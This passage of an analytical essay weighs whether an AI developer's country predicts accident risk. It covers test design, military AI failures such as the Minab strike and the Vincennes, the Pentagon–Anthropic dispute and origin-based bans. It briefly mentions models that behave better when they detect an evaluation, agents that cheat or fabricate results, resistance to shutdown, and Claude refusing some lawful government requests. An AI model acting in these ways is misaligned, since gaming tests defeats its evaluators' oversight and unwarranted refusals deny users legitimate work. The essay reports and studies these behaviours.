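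The tests that most resemble accidents show much smaller differences between Chinese and American models than CAISI's tests of safeguards do. This may be partly because American companies have put more work into stopping misuse than into stopping agents from cheating, which nobody knows how to prevent reliably. The evaluator may matter too, because Chinese institutions ran most of the tests that found similar behaviour, while the American government ran the ones that found large gaps. Models that misbehave at similar rates in tests also aren't necessarily equally dangerous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases were the same warning signs that American laboratories see, but "in less capable systems".

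### What a fair test would look like

To isolate the effect of a developer's country, testers would need models that are alike in other ways. Capability and release date are hard to match together, because the American model that equals a Chinese one in ability usually came out several months earlier. One solution is to use a smaller American model, as CAISI did when it compared the prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 for ability and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, with overlapping margins of error. Safety tests could use a similar pair, though a company may train its small models less carefully than its best one.

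Testers would also have to separate country from weight release. The 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested show the difficulty.

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Kimi K2, Seed-OSS, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7, Hunyuan-A13B, Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Max, Doubao Seed 1.8 |
| American | Gemma 3 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |

Suppose open-weight models failed a test 30 percent of the time and closed ones 10 percent, whatever their country. The eight Chinese models would average 25 percent and the five American ones 14 percent, so the Chinese models would look worse even though nationality had no effect. Comparing open-weight models only with each other, and closed models only with each other, removes this error. But the only open-weight model among the five American ones is Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has a trillion. A good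 test would need larger open-weight models from American companies.

Testers should run each closed model twice, with its filters on and with them off. This is practical because CAISI has already measured the capabilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their filters off. For the Chinese models, testers could run the weights alone and then use the developer's own service, as Struppek and colleagues did. The results without filters would show how well each company trained its model, and those with filters would show what its customers get.

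Comparing countries requires models from more developers, not just thousands of runs of the same few models, because companies within each country differ so much. If nationality had no effect, three Chinese developers tested against three American ones would still take the bottom three places by chance once in 20 tests. With six Chinese and four American developers, as in Liu and colleagues' selection, the Chinese developers would take the bottom six places by chance only once in 210.

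The testers would also need to know what each model was trained on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* speculates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. If so, some of its behavior, good or bad, could come from an American model, and comparing it with Claude would reveal less about Chinese developers.

Models can also behave better when they detect a test. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, American models could look safer than they are. Testers could reduce this problem by making tasks resemble real work and checking whether a model's behaviour changes when they remove signs of a test.

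American and Chinese evaluators should both choose the tasks and score the results without knowing which model produced them. China has people who could do this. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own set of tests for frontier risks. Staff from Concordia AI and Z.ai have worked together on risk management for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). CAISI and UK AISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, but they come from allied countries. American and Chinese evaluators would find it harder to share tests for hacking or biological weapons, because the tests could reveal what each government knows. They could start with tests for fabricated results and resistance to shutdown. These behaviours are closer to accidents, and tests for them would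 be less useful to an enemy.

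## Military programmes: secrecy, testing and human control

Outsiders can download and test DeepSeek's models, but not a missile-defence system. Armed forces decide what to build and how long to test it, and they can classify the evidence if a system fails. If nationality affects the risk of accidents anywhere, it should do so in military programmes, because the state commissions the system, commands it and usually investigates its failures.

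### Whether autocrats trust machines more than officers

An autocrat has to fear his own officers, who have the weapons to overthrow him. Software can't join a coup or refuse an order out of conscience, so he might let it make decisions that an elected leader would leave to people. But autonomous software can fail to follow orders, and whoever maintains it could turn it against him. A ruler who insists on making every important decision himself also has little reason to delegate any to software.

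Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated launch system that Westerners call Dead Hand. Engineers considered making it fully automatic, but distrust of machines led them to keep a few officers in a deep bunker in the version that entered service in 1985. Those officers could launch the missiles only if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command had failed.

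Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries are more likely to use risky kinds of autonomy when they fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This fear depends on how vulnerable a country's forces are, and a democracy with a small arsenal could share it. Such autonomy also appeals to some people in strong democracies. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system.

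Critics of using AI in nuclear forces point out that there is very little real data on nuclear war to train the systems on, and that their first realistic test could be an actual crisis. But Horowitz and colleagues also think that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide. Whether a country automates its nuclear forces is therefore a poor guide to its accident risk unless we also know which tasks it automates.

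### Bad news inside armies

A stronger argument against autocracies is that their militaries may test AI systems less thoroughly. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training and discourage units from communicating with each other. These practices would each make it harder to find faults in an AI system. An exercise with a predetermined outcome reveals little, and an officer who owes his job to loyalty may not want to report that an expensive new weapon doesn't work.

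China's military may already be failing to find or report faults in its weapons. Since 2023, Xi Jinping has removed many leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls the country's missiles. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence officials blamed corruption for missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Nobody outside the two governments can confirm this. If it is true, inspectors either did not check the missiles or did not tell their superiors what they found, and the force would probably miss subtle software faults too.

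Talmadge's own cases suggest that this does not apply to every autocracy, though. North Vietnam was authoritarian, but its army trained hard and fought well. South Vietnam's leaders feared coups, and most of their army neither trained hard nor fought well. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on the army late in the war with Iran, and some of his units improved. The habits that harm testing come from a ruler's fear of his own army, which varies between autocracies and over time.

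Democracies have outside checks that most autocracies lack. In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to test weapons independently of their developers. Its last two directors, writing for War on the Rocks (2025), said they had seen the risks of fielding software-based systems without rigorous testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the office's staff by about half that May. The check depends on the government in power, much as China's aviation reforms did.

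Democratic leaders also have motives to hurry, because voters punish them for soldiers' deaths, which makes uncrewed weapons attractive, and a war creates pressure to use whatever is ready. Secrecy limits public scrutiny in peacetime too. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as sharing little about how it applies its policy on autonomous weapons.

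### Faults that begin in procurement

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that existing theories of military accidents neglect how armed forces acquire their software. Militaries often pay contractors to write it, and the soldiers and sailors who will use it have little say in the design. Ding therefore traces accidents back to decisions made during development, before the software reaches the battlefield, and applies this theory to four American cases.

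In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to work out the trend from changing numbers on a small screen during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

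In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had misidentified both aircraft as missiles. Exercises had already revealed that the system misidentified aircraft, but the US Army had not fixed the problem and had trained the crews to trust the software.

In 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain transferred steering between touch-screen consoles without realising it. They thought they had lost control, and the ship hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. In the fourth case, the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the number of flights overwhelmed a planning tool, but an Air Force software unit that worked closely with the tool's users repaired it quickly.

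Ding's explanation applies under any form of government, since any military can buy software from a contractor who never meets the crew. But four American cases can't show whether other countries handle this better or worse. Researchers know what was on the screens of the Vincennes because the United States published an inquiry. Nobody could write the same study about the Chinese navy, so the literature on military accidents makes American forces look unusually prone to them.

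AI could widen the distance between developers and users. The Pentagon now buys models that companies train mainly for civilians and replace every few months. A crew may barely have learned one model's weaknesses before it gets a new model with different ones.

### American, Soviet and Iranian failures

The table sets two of Ding's cases beside a Soviet and an Iranian one.

| Failure | Deaths | Main cause | Disclosure |
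|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, United States, 1988 | 290 | Crew misread correct data from a poorly designed display | Admitted the same day, inquiry published within two months, important facts missing |
| Patriot batteries, United States, 2003 | 3 | Software took aircraft for missiles | Admitted quickly, British and American inquiries published by 2005 |
| Early-warning satellites, Soviet Union, 1983 | 0 | Satellites took sunlight on clouds for missile launches | Secret until after the Soviet collapse |
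| Flight PS752, Iran, 2020 | 176 | Crew failed to realign a launcher's radar after moving it, then fired without approval | Denied for three days, then admitted |

Confusing equipment, hurried use and tense crews contributed to accidents under both types of government. The Iranian crew's mistake, like the American one in 1988, came during fighting. Iran had fired missiles at American bases a few hours earlier and had not closed its airspace to airliners.

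False nuclear alarms allow a closer comparison, because both superpowers had them. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack after someone fed a training scenario into the live warning system. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. Newspapers reported the 1979 alarm within days, two senators published an inquiry in October 1980, and the military built a separate site for tests. When the Soviet system gave a false alarm in September 1983, the Soviet public didn't learn about it for years. The army reprimanded the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, for failing to keep his log, although he had correctly judged the alarm to be false.

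People usually cite Petrov's case to argue for keeping a person in charge. He doubted the satellites because a real attack would have involved more than the five missiles they reported. On the Vincennes, however, the crew made the mistake even though the machine was right. Human control prevents accidents only if people have the time and information to notice a mistake, and the nerve to act on it.

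American disclosure was faster than Soviet disclosure, but not always honest. Officials first claimed, falsely, that Flight 655 had been descending and outside its normal corridor. The public learned only in the early 1990s that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Iran gave up its denial over Flight PS752 so quickly mainly because foreign governments had intelligence that a missile had hit the plane.

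### Rules for autonomous weapons

American policy is the most detailed of any military power's. The Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need. The directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out.

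The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon spokespeople describe it more strictly, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The Pentagon's plans for the future would loosen human control further. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the doctrine. The doctrine describes a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.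 A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revision cut testing short or left commanders less room for judgement. The order requires neither, and yearly review could help because AI changes much faster than the directive has. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours using the update to tighten definitions, since people use "autonomous weapon" for very different systems.

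Chinese military writers often sound more worried about unreliable AI than American leaders do. Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many of the Chinese experts doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat, and they complained about poor data and inadequate testing. This is evidence that Chinese specialists can discuss the problem openly, but it is weaker evidence about what the army will deploy, since specialists may stress a technology's faults to get money to fix them. Chinese strategists also hope that AI will make up for their commanders' lack of war experience, but that inexperience leaves commanders badly placed to notice when the software is wrong.

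At the United Nations in 2022, China described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, act with no human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

Russia opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Some of its drones in Ukraine can follow a target with onboard software after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Ukraine, a democracy fighting for survival, has developed drones that do the same. Both countries have this capability more because of electronic jamming than because of their systems of government.

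In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to analyse satellite warnings, and a false warning might lead the person in control to make the wrong decision. The statement has no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it. The commitment that Bessent reported after the November 2026 summit is broader, but it is not in writing.

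### The strike on the school at Minab

The most serious recent failure in a military campaign that used AI was American. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

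Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017 and a playground in 2018. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

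The planners were in a hurry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. They used Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps plan attacks. Staff had once taken hours to prepare target lists, and the officials said Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

The officials also said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

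Hegseth had meanwhile cut by about 90 percent the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

A simple formula shows how faster planning can kill more people even if the software works as designed:

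*wrong targets hit = targets × share with wrong records × share of errors that checks miss*

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 records are wrong. If the checks catch nine of the errors, the attackers hit one wrong target. If the checks catch only half, they hit five. Software that speeds up planning increases the number of targets, and it also weakens the checks if each person assumes that the machine has already done them. The staff's mistaken faith in Maven is the kind of error that can weaken checks in this way.

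In September, independent experts on a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, that it had failed to verify the target and that this was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts thought the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the State Department gave the report no credibility. The mission said the attackers had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, whereas the Pentagon officials stressed the outdated record.

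| Claim about Minab | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | UN mission and officials from the Pentagon inquiry | Strong evidence, but Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting records were out of date | Officials from the inquiry, supported by satellite images | Probable, though the inquiry's report is unpublished |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Officials from the inquiry | Plausible, on unnamed sources alone |
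| Maven itself malfunctioned | No named investigator | Not established, and Palantir denies it |
| The strike was a war crime | UN mission | A finding of "reasonable grounds", not a court's verdict |

No one has shown that an AI system independently decided to attack the school in Minab. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people made the final decisions. The strike was not a loss of control, but it still counts as an accident, however reckless, if the attackers believed they were hitting a military site.

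The aftermath does not fully support either side's view of democracies. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Yet in July Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

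Iran admitted within three days that it had shot down Flight PS752, so an autocracy under foreign pressure was quicker to accept blame than the United States has been over Minab. American disclosure also varies between administrations. In 2021 the Pentagon took less than three weeks to admit that a drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians and no militants. The Biden administration then built up the teams that Hegseth later cut.

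After Minab, some US officials were willing to talk to reporters, newspapers were free to print what they said, and legislators tried to force publication. This openness can help prevent a repeat even while the government stays silent. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and that the feature has already caught some errors.

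### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how far the American military could trust AI, and on whose terms. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, the day before the war began, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

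Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons was about accidents, while the one on surveillance was about misuse. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. The known failures of AI agents make this position reasonable. A developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, though it can't see the classified conditions in which the customer will use it.

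The Pentagon also had a safety argument. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and Pentagon officials said Anthropic's restrictions meant commanders could not rely on the model for lawful tasks. An unexpected refusal can cost lives, just as a wrong answer can. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, Anthropic later resolved those refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery.

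The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and was made in retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

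A Chinese company could hardly sue its own defence ministry over such a demand and win in any court. American developers have more power to refuse, and a refusal can keep an unreliable system out of a weapon. But the Pentagon now bars contractors from using either DeepSeek or Claude in their work for it, and it excluded Claude partly because of a safety limit. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that this would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

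On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three earlier rulings that favoured the government.

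## What it takes to get from nationality to risk

Neither the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek nor its ban on Claude depended on a measurement of how often the model causes accidents. Anyone who wants to estimate that from a developer's country has to get through a chain of steps:

*country → institutions and incentives → this developer's practice → this system's behaviour → exposure → accident → containment*

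Each arrow is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

| Step | What someone must show | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Country → institutions and incentives | Developers there face pressures or rules that developers elsewhere don't | Other countries have the same pressures, or nobody enforces the rules |
| Institutions → this developer's practice | This developer tests less, or is slower to stop, as a result | Foreign customers or the company's own managers push the other way |
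| Practice → this system's behaviour | The system fails more often as a result | Nobody knows how to prevent the fault, or another company retrains the model |
| Behaviour → exposure | People use the system where the fault can do harm | The system has few users or little access |
| Exposure → accident | The fault gets past the user's checks | Someone reviews the output or can undo the action |
| Accident → containment | People there notice, disclose or respond more slowly | The harm happens abroad, or is over in minutes |

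Even one of the best-documented cases of a possible link between nationality and risk is mostly guesswork beyond the model's measured behaviour. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects. China's content rules are well documented, but the link between them and this behaviour is unproven. Nobody has published how often programmers mention such subjects, how much of the code goes into use without review, or whether it has harmed anyone. If the code runs on a server in Germany, the German owner can find and fix the flaw without help from Chinese officials.

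A long chain of steps can be unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. If each of the six steps had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 26 percent. But a country can also affect risk through fewer steps. For example, a government that hides accidents makes them worse even if its developers are as careful as any others.

### How much a country shapes its companies

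Research on other industries gives some idea of how strong the early steps are. Stulz, Doidge and Karolyi's *Why Do Countries Matter So Much for Corporate Governance?* examines ratings of corporate governance and disclosure around the world. In a later version of the study, country features explained 39 to 73 percent of the variation in these ratings, while observable company features explained 4 to 22 percent. This is good evidence for the view that nationality matters.

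Taras, Steel and Kirkman pooled 558 studies in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. They argue that a country is a good stand-in for a culture only if people within it are alike and people in different countries are not. They suggest that it may be better to group people by occupation, by social class, or by whether their society is free or oppressed. The last of these gives some support to arguments that infer risk from regime type.

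The two results are compatible because governance ratings measure things that laws and investors can demand, while values are personal. A developer's country is therefore probably a better guide to what the developer must publish than to how careful its engineers are, so arguments about AI based on national character are weaker than those based on law.

A company can also escape some of its country's influence. Stulz and colleagues found that access to global capital markets gave companies stronger reasons to govern themselves well and made their home country's legal protections for investors less important. A Chinese developer with many foreign customers might likewise take more care than Chinese law requires if those customers asked for evidence of safety.

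### The ecological fallacy

Even if developers in one country had more accidents on average, it would be a mistake to assume that any particular developer there is more dangerous than one elsewhere. Statisticians call this kind of mistake the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" refers to data about groups.

The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. About 9.9 percent of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of people born in the United States, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.118. But across the 48 states, those with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and the correlation was −0.526. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in states where the native-born were well educated. Someone with only the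 state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the United States.

Group data can also exaggerate a real relationship. Many states gave Black Americans much worse schooling, and Black Americans were more often illiterate than white Americans. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 across individuals, but it rose to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions. Countries are large groups too, so comparisons between them may exaggerate in the same way.

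Totals for a group don't show which members have which characteristics. Suppose a country has ten AI developers, four of them careless, and two accidents in a year. The careless developers may have caused both accidents, or careful developers may have caused both because they had the most capable systems. The national totals are the same in either case, so they can't show whether carelessness or more capable systems led to the accidents.

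Comparisons between nations can mislead about the people or companies within them. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, points out that more religious countries report lower satisfaction with life, with a correlation of −0.50, while studies of individuals find that more religious people are more satisfied. Similarly, the evidence that technological disasters are more common in countries with corrupt officials doesn't show which companies in those countries run dangerous plants.

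The opposite mistake is to ignore the group. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls this the atomistic fallacy, in which researchers draw conclusions about groups from data on individuals. An unvaccinated child is safer from measles in a town where most other children are vaccinated, but examining the child wouldn't reveal this. Similarly, even a perfect test of an AI model can't show how well the authorities would respond to an accident it caused.

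### An invented example with an audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. In country A, 60 percent of developers have good safety practice, and in country B only 20 percent do. A developer with good practice has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and a developer without it has a 10 percent chance. If we know only a developer's country, its risk is

*A: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%*

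*B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%*

Now suppose an auditor passes the developer. An auditor who is right 90 percent of the time passes 90 percent of good developers and 10 percent of careless ones.

| What we know about the developer | Risk if from A | Risk if from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only its country | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| It passed an audit that is right 90% of the time | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| It passed an audit that is right 99% of the time | 2.1% | 2.3% |
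| It certainly has good practice | 2% | 2% |

Developers that pass the 90 percent audit are more likely to be careless in B than in A, because careless developers are more common in B. Of 100 developers in A, 54 good ones and 4 careless ones pass, so about 7 percent of those that pass are careless. Of 100 in B, 18 good ones and 8 careless ones pass, so almost a third are careless. Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases, where a positive test is often a false alarm.

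A developer's country is therefore a usable basis for guessing its risk when nothing else is known, and still adds information when audits are weak. The country becomes irrelevant once the developer's practice is known for certain. Even the weaker audit is more informative than the country, since a developer from B that passes it has a risk of 4.5 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for an unaudited developer from A. A developer from A that fails it has a risk of 8.9 percent, higher than the average in B.

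Nobody knows how often real AI audits are right. Assuming 99 percent accuracy would be optimistic, since models can behave better when they detect a test.

Exposure can reverse the ranking of the countries. Suppose each developer in A runs three systems, each developer in B runs one, and the percentages above apply to each system. For every 100 developers, A would have 15.6 accidents a year and B would have 8.4. If the accidents were equally severe, A would cause nearly twice as much harm, even though its developers were more careful on average. A's total would be larger whenever its exposure was more than about 1.6 times B's.

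Better audits would not remove this difference. If every developer in both countries followed good practice, country A would have six accidents and country B two. A hospital choosing one system should look at the risk per system, while a government worried about accidents worldwide should look at the total.

### When the country should still count

The example assumes that an honest auditor can examine the developer and that the developer keeps its good habits afterwards. A government can undermine both assumptions, so there are four conditions under which a developer's country should still count after an audit.

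One way a developer's nationality could affect risk is through direct state command. A government could order a defence contractor to put an untested system into service, and an audit of the contractor would miss that order.

Secrecy can make an audit nearly worthless. Suppose B's government hides so much that the auditor passes half of the careless developers there and 90 percent of the good ones. A developer from B that passes would have a 7.5 percent risk, only slightly below the 8.4 percent for an unaudited developer there. An outsider should then give little weight to the pass and more to what is known about the country.

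The country also counts if its government can override a developer's safety decision. Suppose a developer in B certainly has good practice, but there is a 10 percent chance each year that officials will order it to drop its precautions. Its risk becomes

*0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%*

The same developer would have a risk of 2 percent in a country whose government could not override it. But a government can also use this power to make a developer more cautious. Beijing held back its companies' chatbots in 2023, and Washington made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in 2026. Showing that the power raises accident risk therefore requires evidence that officials are more likely to use it to remove precautions than to add them.

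Concealing a failure can increase the harm it does, and good practice beforehand does not prevent concealment. If officials in B hid accidents and this doubled the damage from each one, B's 8.4 accidents would do as much harm as 16.8 of A's. That is slightly more harm than A's 15.6 accidents would do, despite A's greater exposure.

An obvious objection is that these conditions are national, since independent courts, a free press and limits on officials' power are features of countries. If Chinese developers are riskier because their government can silence them, it seems pedantic to say the cause is secrecy and not nationality.

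The conditions that affect accident risk, such as secrecy and independent testing, vary within a country and over time. In China, secrecy hinders the testing of military software much more than the testing of DeepSeek's open weights. China let foreign investigators visit a plane crash site within hours in 2004, but has published no full report on a 2022 crash. The Pentagon halved the staff of its testing office in a single month. Safety can also improve quickly, as it did when Korean Air reformed its cockpit practices. Someone who tracks only nationality, rather than these conditions, will miss such changes.

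This reply only partly succeeds. The Communist Party's power to give orders to companies hardly varies, since it applies to every Chinese developer and has lasted for decades. A developer's being Chinese is therefore strong evidence that the Party has this power over it, but much weaker evidence of how often officials will use the power to make a system less safe.

### Rules that go by origin

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order, dated 24 July, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. According to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*, Belgium, Italy and Taiwan also ban officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, India and several other countries restrict it.

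Some American legislators want to go further than the order on DeepSeek, which targets one company. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models that originate in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to PYMNTS. ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’* mentions exemptions for purposes such as research. The bill would treat every developer in those countries alike, so Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which public hijacking attacks failed to take over in CAISI's test, would be in the same category as DeepSeek's models.

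The department's reasons for the order mainly concern espionage. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the threats come from DeepSeek's country of origin, while others could also apply to American models.

| Reason for the ban | What the danger depends on | Could a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and personal data go to servers in China | Where the model runs | Yes, by checking where the data goes |
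| Chinese authorities can demand the data | Which law governs the company holding it | No |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has security flaws | The quality of the app | Yes, by inspecting the app |
| The models may contain malware | What the developer put into them | Only partly, since a saboteur would try to hide it |

A developer's country is a sound reason to worry about espionage, even after good tests have made it nearly irrelevant to most accidents. Unlike an ordinary fault, espionage is designed to evade auditors. And even a thorough test can't show what a company will do if its government gives it an order next year.

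But the argument is strongest for DeepSeek's own service, because an agency that ran the downloaded model on its own isolated machines would not send its prompts to China. The department still banned American products built on DeepSeek, and the flaws it cited were in the iPhone app, which is separate from the model. The remaining justification for banning those products is that the model itself might contain something harmful. That is possible, but the published reasons include no evidence that DeepSeek put anything harmful in it.

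The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Diplomacy affects such measures too. In June 2026 the United States was holding off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). An interagency committee had approved the additions the year before. There may have been good reasons to wait, but a list that depends on relations with China is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous.

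### Rules that test the system

The invented example can also show how well an origin rule would prevent accidents. Suppose A and B each have 100 developers and a government wants to buy only from safe ones.

| Rule | Developers allowed | Careless ones among them | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 120 | 6.8% |
| Ban everyone from B | 100 | 40 | 5.2% |
| Audit everyone, right 90% of the time | 84 | 12 | 3.1% |
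| Ban B and audit A, right 90% of the time | 58 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Audit everyone, right 99% of the time | About 80 | About 1 | 2.1% |

The ban reduces the average risk, but it lets in all 40 of A's careless developers and excludes B's 20 good ones. An audit would do better than the ban if it were right more than about 70 percent of the time. Combining the ban with the weaker audit cuts the risk further but loses 18 good developers from B. Adding the ban to the better audit would barely reduce the risk further.

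This comparison leaves out how much more work audits take than a ban. An auditor has to examine every developer again whenever its systems change, while a government can ban developers by nationality in one decision. A government that needs to act quickly, or has no competent auditors, may reasonably start with nationality.

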